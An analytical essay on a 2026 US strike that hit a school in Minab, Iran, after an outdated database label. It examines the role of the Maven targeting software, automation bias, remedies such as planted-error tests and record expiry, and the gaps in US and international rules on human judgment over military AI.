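A full team might also have missed the school. With a 40-hour week to review 1,000 targets, ten people would have 24 minutes for each target, while one person would have less than two and a half. Twenty-four minutes is enough for an internet search, and the school had been online for years. But the team might have spent its time on power stations or crowded city centres and never opened the file on a naval base. Current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented the deaths in Iran.

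Targeting staff start with a list of enemy sites and look for reasons to remove one. The team's main advantage would have been starting with a map of schools and clinics and checking which of them were on the target list. That check does not depend on the old military label.

### What Maven did, and who approved the strike

The Washington Post reported in March that Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. Just Security describes officers at Central Command creating the coordinates themselves from DIA data.

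These accounts may describe different stages of the same work. The United States had planned for war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post, "If it wasn't already on a target list, I would be surprised." Maven may therefore have ranked a target that people had chosen years earlier.

Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's label would not have exposed the mistake. A three-star commander usually gives the final approval, but it is not publicly known who gave it for this building. Cooper, the head of Central Command, had already said that humans always make the final decision, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made this one. Bloomberg's account is consistent with Petraeus's view, since it describes Maven as informing a human decision.

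It is unclear whether there was another chance to intervene after the first missile hit. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound. By its account, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first, and the second struck that room. If the move took several minutes, someone watching the site could perhaps have cancelled the later strikes. But the UN mission counted two missiles, and a father standing outside told the Post that the later blasts came five or ten seconds after the first, which would have left no time to intervene.

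### What is official and what is not

The Pentagon has said little on the record. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that the Navy fired Tomahawk cruise missiles in southern Iran that day. According to Shalev, Cooper said on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Crow's letter says the Pentagon had still not publicly accepted responsibility in October.

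There is stronger evidence for the wrong label than for most other claims about the decision. Several news organisations reported that the preliminary inquiry blamed outdated data, and anyone can see from satellite images that the building had been separate from the base for about a decade. Nearly everything else comes from unnamed officials, including the bypassed warnings, Maven's recommendation and the absence of a civilian-harm review.

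In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators considered American forces reckless. Just Security had argued earlier that a mistake based on an old database would probably not be a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, which requires intent and knowledge. It added that a case against commanders would be hard to make without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the building. The warnings CNN later reported concerned old data in general, so they fall short of that evidence, but they make the charge of recklessness easier to support.

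An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted the Pentagon's investigation in April, and Central Command then held on to it. President Trump, who had at first suggested that Iran was responsible, told Fox News in July that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

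The delay could lead to more deaths, because other entries in the same database may contain similar mistakes. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although the information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. By early July, nobody had ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the strike. An American official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review, but one of Cohen's sources said that both could have been done at the same time. Larry Lewis, the specialist on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

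### Was it the software, the staff or the data?

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who they said had missed changes in satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make these mistakes because it can take in far more information, and that even an internet search could have prevented the strike. Samaa TV reports that officials familiar with the preliminary inquiry also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

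*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, by Crootof (2026), compares the Minab strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed 10 civilians whom American forces had misidentified.

Albergotti is right that software could have found the school if someone had given it recent images and told it to look for contradictions. But software that ranks the entries in an old database will miss anything the database lacks. He also writes that the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets, which is hard to reconcile with the Post's account of Maven suggesting targets for the campaign.

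Six months later, Bloomberg's sources described a chain of failures that involved the software. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists them as outdated intelligence, the cuts to civilian-protection staff, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. The headline of this partisan newsletter goes further than its text, which treats AI as one of three causes. Some people at Central Command reportedly trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do.

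Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The first statement is compatible with what Bloomberg's sources said. Nobody was checking for old data if the staff thought Maven was doing it and the company thought it was the staff's job.

Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry than most of Albergotti's and spoke when more was known, so their account probably deserves more weight. It also includes the human errors he described. The two sides differ mainly over how much Maven contributed, and one way to judge that is to consider what would have happened without each cause. If the record had been correct, neither Maven nor a reviewer would have had a reason to pick the building. Even with the old record, someone would probably have noticed the school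 during a proper re-check. The strike might well have happened without Maven, since the site was probably already on a list. But the military might then have struck far fewer than 1,000 targets in a day, and its staff might have had more time for this one.

### Why another approval would not have helped

The checks on the school differed in whether they could have added anything to the old record.

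| Check | Did it happen? | What it could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews of the database entry | Yes, reportedly several | Visible changes, if the reviewer compared images |
| Analyst's note in 2019 | Yes, in an unconnected tool | The changes at the site |
| Re-check after warnings of old data | No, according to unnamed sources | A current picture |
| Target vetting | Unknown | Recent intelligence from other agencies |
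| Civilian-harm review | No, according to unnamed sources | The locations of schools and clinics |
| Maven's recommendation | Yes, according to unnamed sources | Apparently nothing about the building's use |
| Legal review | Unknown, though doctrine calls for it | Nothing, if the lawyer saw only the file |
| Final approval | Presumably, by an unknown person | Nothing, if the commander saw only the file |

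The last three checks have the same limitation, because the file is internally consistent but doesn't match reality. The machine and the reviewer share all the errors, so the catch rate is zero however careful the reviewer is.

Suppose a database lists 1,000 military sites, but 50 of them are now civilian. A reviewer who relies on the database approves all 1,000, so 5% of the approved targets are wrong. If a lawyer and a general also approve them using the same database, the figure is still 5%. Now suppose one reviewer gets a new image of every site, recognises 90% of the civilian ones, and wrongly rejects 5% of the military ones. That reviewer approves about 900 targets, of which 5, or roughly half of one percent, are wrong. The reviewer also rejects about 48 correct targets, at least until someone looks again.

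Extra approvals can even do harm if people treat them as extra evidence. A commander who sees that an analyst, a lawyer and software all accepted a target may think three sources have confirmed it, when all three relied on the same one. Just Security warns that AI may have given the old label "a false aura of analytical confidence".

This kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map, and killed three people. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database upkeep had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin". Software increases the scale of the problem because it can turn every old entry in a database into a recommendation within minutes.

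### Was it automation bias?

Automation bias is a different problem because it depends on how people treat a machine's advice, although both problems can end with a person approving a machine's mistake. If the reviewers would have approved the school from the same target list on paper from a clerk, because the DIA had labelled it a military site, the software's authority made no difference. If they had a clear picture of a playground in front of them and approved the strike because Maven had ranked the site highly, that would be automation bias. Training people to be sceptical of software may help with automation bias, but reviewers who had only the old record would still have no way to discover that the site was a school.

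There is strong evidence that a shared record was wrong. Satellite images show that the label was out of date, and the preliminary inquiry reportedly blamed it. Albergotti's and Bloomberg's sources also agree about the label, though they disagree about AI.

The evidence for automation bias is weaker and comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. If some staff did not look for outdated intelligence because they expected Maven to flag it, they made an omission error, like the students in Skitka's flight simulator who stopped watching their gauges. That error could have contributed to the strike by removing a reason to seek new evidence.

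CNN reported that commanders overrode automatic warnings about old data to save time, when they would have done better to trust them. That is a different failure from deferring to a machine. Bloomberg reported that the software failed to flag old data, which is hard to reconcile with CNN's account. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in one system and the staff were looking at another. The investigators' interviews with the people involved in the strike may show what they had on their screens.

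## Training, design and rules meant to restore scrutiny

Reviewers let wrongful strikes through for different reasons, so a remedy for one failure may not help with another. Training analysts to doubt their software would not have shown them that the building in Minab was a school. A new photograph is of little use to an analyst who has only 20 seconds to look at it. Armed forces have published very little about how well any remedy works in real targeting cells, so the evidence comes mostly from laboratories, aviation and past accidents.

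### Training on what the system gets wrong

Kahn and colleagues want people to qualify before they use an AI system, and to requalify when it changes. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, where pilots could know the aircraft well and still be unprepared for its new software. Boeing added software that helped keep the aircraft stable, but did not explain it well to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and American investigators found that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing assumed they would.

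Training mainly addresses automation bias, and the evidence for it is encouraging but limited. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as young civilians, though perhaps only because they were better at recognising aircraft. Training does not help reviewers catch errors they have no means of seeing.

Training also barely slows operations, because most of it happens before the fighting. It takes more time if the software keeps changing. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). If a new model arrived every month and requalifying took a day, reviewers would lose about one working day in 20. That is manageable, but someone has to discover a model's weaknesses before reviewers can learn about them, and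 a month is little time to find them.

### Showing the evidence before the recommendation

A reviewer who reads "naval headquarters" before looking at a photograph will tend to see a naval headquarters. A display could instead have the reviewer identify the building from a recent, unlabeled photograph before showing the software's recommendation.

The experimental evidence for this idea is mixed. Answering first may have protected people in the aircraft task, but it did not protect Holbrook's participants. It probably helps only people who have good evidence to base an answer on.

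The reviewer can guess the software's recommendation, because a file reaches them only if the software proposed it. To make guessing harder, the display could mix each proposed building with two ordinary ones from the same district. If each building takes a minute to review, the check takes three minutes per target instead of one. That delay hardly matters for a bridge but might for a truck that is about to leave.

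Adding warnings is easier than redesigning the review, but people can ignore warnings. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023, after regulators linked foreseeable misuse of its driver-assistance software to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla updated the software to make alerts more prominent but provided no training. The regulator opened a new investigation four months later. Too many alerts can also make an important one easy to miss, as happened in 2009 to the crew of Air France Flight 447, who did not recognise that their aircraft was stalling.

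CNN's sources said commanders had bypassed warnings about old data in the Iran case. Software that blocked a file from being forwarded until someone attached a current image would be harder to bypass than a warning, but it would also be slower.

### Planted errors

Armed forces don't publish what share of errors their reviewers catch, and may not know. They could find out by slipping files they know to be wrong into the normal queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. Airport security services do something similar with images of fake weapons, and Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe used the same method to test specialists who read mammograms.

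A team can roughly measure its catch rate by planting errors in as few as 20 files. If it catches 16 of 20, its true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 58% and 92%. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. At six minutes per file, reviewing 100 planted files takes ten hours of staff time in total across the team.

Planting errors may also make reviewers more attentive. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, adding 100 planted errors raises the share of wrong proposals from 1% to 10%. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 30% of the objects at the 1% rate and 16% at the 10% rate. Reviewers who behaved the same way would catch about 8 of the 10 real errors instead of 7, if the real errors resembled the planted ones.

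The errors the force plants determine what the test measures. If the coordinates in a file contradict its photograph, the test shows whether reviewers read the file. To test whether they look beyond it, the force could label a real school as a barracks throughout the file. A team that relied on the file alone would approve the target. The force would also need a software lock to prevent any planted target that reviewers approved from reaching a weapon.

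### A second reviewer with separate sources

A second reviewer can catch errors the first could not see if the two use different sources, but adds little when both read the same record. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams could provide this kind of check before the cuts, because they worked from lists of schools and religious buildings. A second check needs more staff, but it need not cause much delay if both reviewers work at the same time.

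Two reviewers who work separately can also show how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 35 wrong targets in a batch and the other finds 40, with 28 on both lists. The first reviewer found 28 of the second's 40, which suggests a catch rate of 70%. If 35 errors are 70% of the total, the batch contains about 50 errors. Together the reviewers found 47, so about 3 remain.

This estimate fails if both reviewers rely on the same old database. Another 50 targets might be wrong in ways that neither reviewer could detect, and the estimate would still be 50. A force could then conclude that its review was nearly perfect when it was missing half the errors.

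### Fewer targets and fresher intelligence

Limiting the number of targets per reviewer directly addresses rushed reviews. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, one person can complete 16 in an eight-hour shift, and reviewing 1,000 targets in a day requires 63 people. A commander with 20 reviewers could approve at most 320 targets a day. This limit slows strikes more openly than any other remedy, so commanders are likely to resist it or ask for exceptions.

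More time alone does not help reviewers who check the wrong thing, like the Israeli officers who confirmed only that a target was male. The limit on review pace would work better with planted errors. A commander could lower the limit when the team caught a smaller share of those errors, and raise it if the team kept catching them at a faster pace.

An expiry rule would address old records by barring the use of a database entry for a strike unless someone had confirmed it within a set period. In the earlier invented example, in which 1% of military buildings pass into civilian use each year, about 96 of 1,000 entries would be wrong after ten years without updates. If someone had properly confirmed every entry within the past 90 days, two or three would be wrong.

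The workload is modest. A database with 10,000 sites would need about 111 confirmations a day. At two hours per confirmation, that would occupy 28 analysts, who would do nearly all of the work before a war began. Moving targets are different because information about a person or a vehicle may expire within minutes.

American guidance is for commands to avoid images more than 90 days old, yet the imagery behind the Minab strike was reportedly seven years old. Reviewers had also revalidated the school as a target several times. An expiry rule therefore has to block the strike rather than advise against it, and it has to require new evidence for each renewal so that a busy analyst can't renew an entry just by changing the date.

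### Learning from strikes, and pausing after the worst

Assessment after a strike is the only remedy that can show a force its real error rate. A random sample of strikes would be enough. For example, 5% of the roughly 13,000 American strikes in Iran would be 650 strikes. If investigators found that 5% of those were wrong, the true error rate for the whole campaign would probably lie between 3% and 7%. The sample has to be random because a force that investigates only notorious cases learns nothing about small strikes that nobody reported.

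Investigation takes drones and analysts away from other work, but it doesn't delay strikes. Access is a bigger problem, because investigators can rarely visit an enemy's city during a war, and a satellite can show that a bomb destroyed a house but seldom who was inside.

Brian Hudson proposes a stronger measure in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation. He compares this to the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team that exceeds an agreed level of failure stops releasing new features until it has fixed the problem. The ICRC has made the milder recommendation that forces re-test or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their safety or legality.

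A pause is meant to stop a fault from causing more deaths. The American campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day in its first 38 days. If 1% of the targets had the same fault as the Minab entry, each day without a pause would have added three or four wrongful strikes.

Suspending the software is also the most disruptive remedy, and an enemy could trigger it by faking an atrocity. It might not remove the fault, because analysts choosing targets by hand would use the same database. After Minab, a narrower pause might have prevented nearly as much harm by halting strikes on each fixed site until someone had confirmed its database entry with new evidence. Urgent strikes could have continued, as could strikes on sites that analysts had recently checked.

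### What Central Command changed after Minab

US Central Command changed its procedures but did not adopt a public stop rule. By September 2026 it had made dozens of changes to Maven with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders still decide.

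These changes fit the reported failures. Some staff had expected Maven to flag old intelligence, which it did not do, and the school's website could have exposed the mistake. The stricter refresh also resembles an expiry date, although it is not publicly known whether it blocks a strike or only requires another look.

Maven still cannot correct the military's master records, so an analyst who discovers that a proposed target is a school has to get someone else to change the entry. If the correction stays inside Maven, as the 2019 note about Minab stayed in an unconnected tool, staff who use another system could propose the same building again. The reported changes do not include rebuilding the civilian-harm teams, and the public account gives no figures on how many wrong targets the new checks have stopped.

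### When a second machine helps

A second AI system can check targets that AI has recommended if it has different data. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. Software could do this for every target on a list, which people in a hurry will not do.

In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, 50 are wrong. An automated checker compares each target with recent images and public maps. It flags 90% of the wrong targets and 5% of the correct ones, or about 93 in total. At two hours per target, human review of the flagged targets takes 186 hours, compared with 2,000 for the whole list. If the reviewers judge every flagged target correctly, the only wrongful strikes that go ahead are on the 5 wrong targets the checker missed. Automated checking is one of the few remedies that could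 improve review without slowing the campaign much.

If the second machine was trained to recognize barracks from the same database, or reads only the file the first produced, it may flag none of the 50. Buying it from a different company would not help, because two very different programs will both classify a school as a barracks if their only information is a record that lists it as one. Central Command's changes seem to include both a check that brings in new data, from open-source intelligence, and software that looks for inconsistencies in existing intelligence. The software will find none if every record repeats the same mistake.

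Reviewers may also stop looking at targets the second machine has not flagged, which include all the errors it missed. An enemy could also exploit the check by marking a barracks as a school on a public map. ARI warns that adversaries will feed false data to military AI. Both problems are easier to manage if the second machine can send a target to a person but can never clear one. A false school on a map would then take up two hours of an analyst's time, and errors planted as a test could show how often the machine misses real ones.

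### What American policy demands

The remedies suggest testing any rule on human supervision by asking whether an armed force could comply with it by having a person approve every strike, even if that person reviewed the targets badly.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. This wording concerns the quality of judgment, but the directive sets no level and no method for checking whether a crew has reached it. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

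One reason to keep the wording flexible is that a level of scrutiny that suited a missile defence crew would be far too low for a planned strike on a building. The Pentagon could leave the level open and still require forces to measure it. The directive already requires rigorous verification of a weapon's hardware and software, but it does not require the human reviewer to pass similar tests.

The directive's limited scope is a larger gap. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it probably doesn't cover Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't fire weapons. DiNapoli also sees a regulatory gap in the use of AI to develop targets. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, says the directive's purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", but the missile in Minab hit the building that people had meant to hit.

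The January 2026 strategy works against these measures. Kane and Chaudhry report that it created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless a law imposes them. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not law, so the board may be able to waive its testing rules too. The strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt new models within 30 days, but Kane and Chaudhry describe no comparable numerical standard for how well people must check the models' output.

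President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as an obscure document at the centre of a fierce argument in Washington over the use of AI in bombing. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to use the update to tighten its definitions. The memorandum called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which concerns who makes decisions rather than how well they make them, but it did not ask for a definition of "appropriate levels".

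More usefully, the memorandum orders two things within 120 days: a curriculum that covers the limitations of AI as well as its capabilities, and standard methods for testing AI systems. Kane and Chaudhry object that it provides no money for making sure that AI is reliable and names no office responsible for the work. They are right about the money, but the objection about responsibility is a little too strong, because the memorandum assigns a strategy for AI risk and assurance to the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency.

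The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that accountability stays within the military chain of command, without an outside regulator. The memorandum's accountability section covers censorship, surveillance and the rights of American citizens. Foreign civilians appear only in the introduction, which mentions precise operations that minimise harm to them.

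The same memorandum revoked the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and the guidance attached to it. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from decisions critical to the president's use of nuclear weapons. The ban has therefore probably lapsed, though other rules on nuclear weapons may still apply. Even for nuclear decisions, the guidance required a person in the process but set no standard for what that person had to check.

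### Bills in Congress

Congress could close some of these gaps. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive it, but the phrase would be no clearer.

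As Hudson describes it, the House committee's draft would require the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that support or materially influence target development and recommendations to attack. That would include software like Maven. Together the two drafts would cover the right systems, but neither would require anyone to find out how many errors the reviewers catch.

ARI's proposals are closer to being measurable. Its five-second minimum would regulate the time spent on a decision but not the decision's quality, and commanders could waive it. ARI also wants suppliers to document, before the Pentagon signs a contract, how they tested a system, what data they trained it on and how it is known to fail. A reviewer could use that information, but the certificate would cover only the machine, not the person supervising it.

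### International texts

The US-led Political Declaration on military AI, issued in 2023, covers targeting software as well as weapons and calls for training that reduces automation bias. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, quotes its central commitment, that senior officials "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of military AI. The declaration is not legally binding, and each government can decide for itself what counts as effective.

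The UN expert group's working text of May 2025 included measures to mitigate automation bias among operators. These address the risk that a supervisor is present but still fails, though the text set no limit on how often that may happen. It covered only autonomous weapons. The mandate that governments agreed in Geneva in November 2026 has not yet produced a text.

| Rule or proposal | Does it cover targeting software? | What it demands of the human check |
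|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Probably not | "Appropriate" judgment, with no measure |
| January 2026 strategy | Yes | No known standard, but a deadline for adopting models |
| June 2026 memorandum | Yes | Training and test methods, with no required level |
| House draft bill | Yes | Extends existing policy |
| ARI's minimum time | No | Five seconds, with exceptions |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Yes | "Appropriate" oversight and training, with no measure |
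| UN working text, May 2025 | No | Steps against automation bias, with no measure |

An inspector could not use any of these to determine that a review was too poor to continue. A measurable rule might require reviewers to catch at least 80% of planted errors at the speed of the real campaign, including some errors that can be found only with outside evidence. The 80% figure is arbitrary, and a military might reasonably demand more for strikes on buildings and less for defence against missiles. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires feasible precautions, could support a rule like this, but lawyers would have to agree on what is feasible.

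In the meantime, as Bode and Watts warned about air defence, governments set the standard by what they accept in practice, and outsiders find that practice hard to check. Bode recounts a UN panel's report that in 2020 forces in Libya used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that explodes on its target, to attack without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator fully controls the drone's missions, but it had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Outsiders could settle such a dispute more easily if the rules required records of what each operator saw and when.

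Some officers are drafting procedures before official doctrine appears. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, compares the policies of Australia's allies and offers five draft procedures that units could adapt in the meantime.

### Would strict requirements help an adversary?

The usual argument against such rules is that the enemy won't follow them. The White House memorandum accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". ARI wants tighter rules but fairly presents the military case that the side that observes, decides and acts faster has an advantage, and that a drone that must wait for approval becomes useless when the enemy jams its radio link. DiNapoli quotes Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, on whether a person could always take part when a machine decides: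 "I don't think that's possible anymore."

That argument is persuasive for missile defence and some drones, and most proposals make exceptions for them, but it is much less persuasive for planned strikes on buildings. Training staff and keeping databases current take staff time before a war, and assessment takes it after a strike. Planted errors take a few hours of reviewers' time. Of the remedies, only pauses and limits on targets are likely to slow a campaign substantially.

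Careless review also makes a force less effective. If 5% of 13,000 strikes hit the wrong place, the force has used at least 650 weapons on targets of no military value. ARI adds that an enemy can exploit a military's reliance on AI by deceiving the software. Kane and Chaudhry think rushed testing may slow adoption, because soldiers who don't know how a model fails learn to distrust it and stop using it.

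Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, questions whether faster strikes win wars. He told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war in Iran has surprised them. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. This weakens the assumption that a few extra hours of checking would have kept the United States from winning. But one war can't show that speed is worthless, since a slower campaign might have gone worse.

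The hardest cases are targets such as mobile missile launchers, which may fire on a city and drive away within minutes. Applying a limit of 16 targets per reviewer to these cases could lead to deaths, so a commander would need the authority to waive it. If the rules also required commanders to record each waiver and the type of target, an inspector could see whether they were using waivers for launchers or for buildings that had stood in the same place for years.
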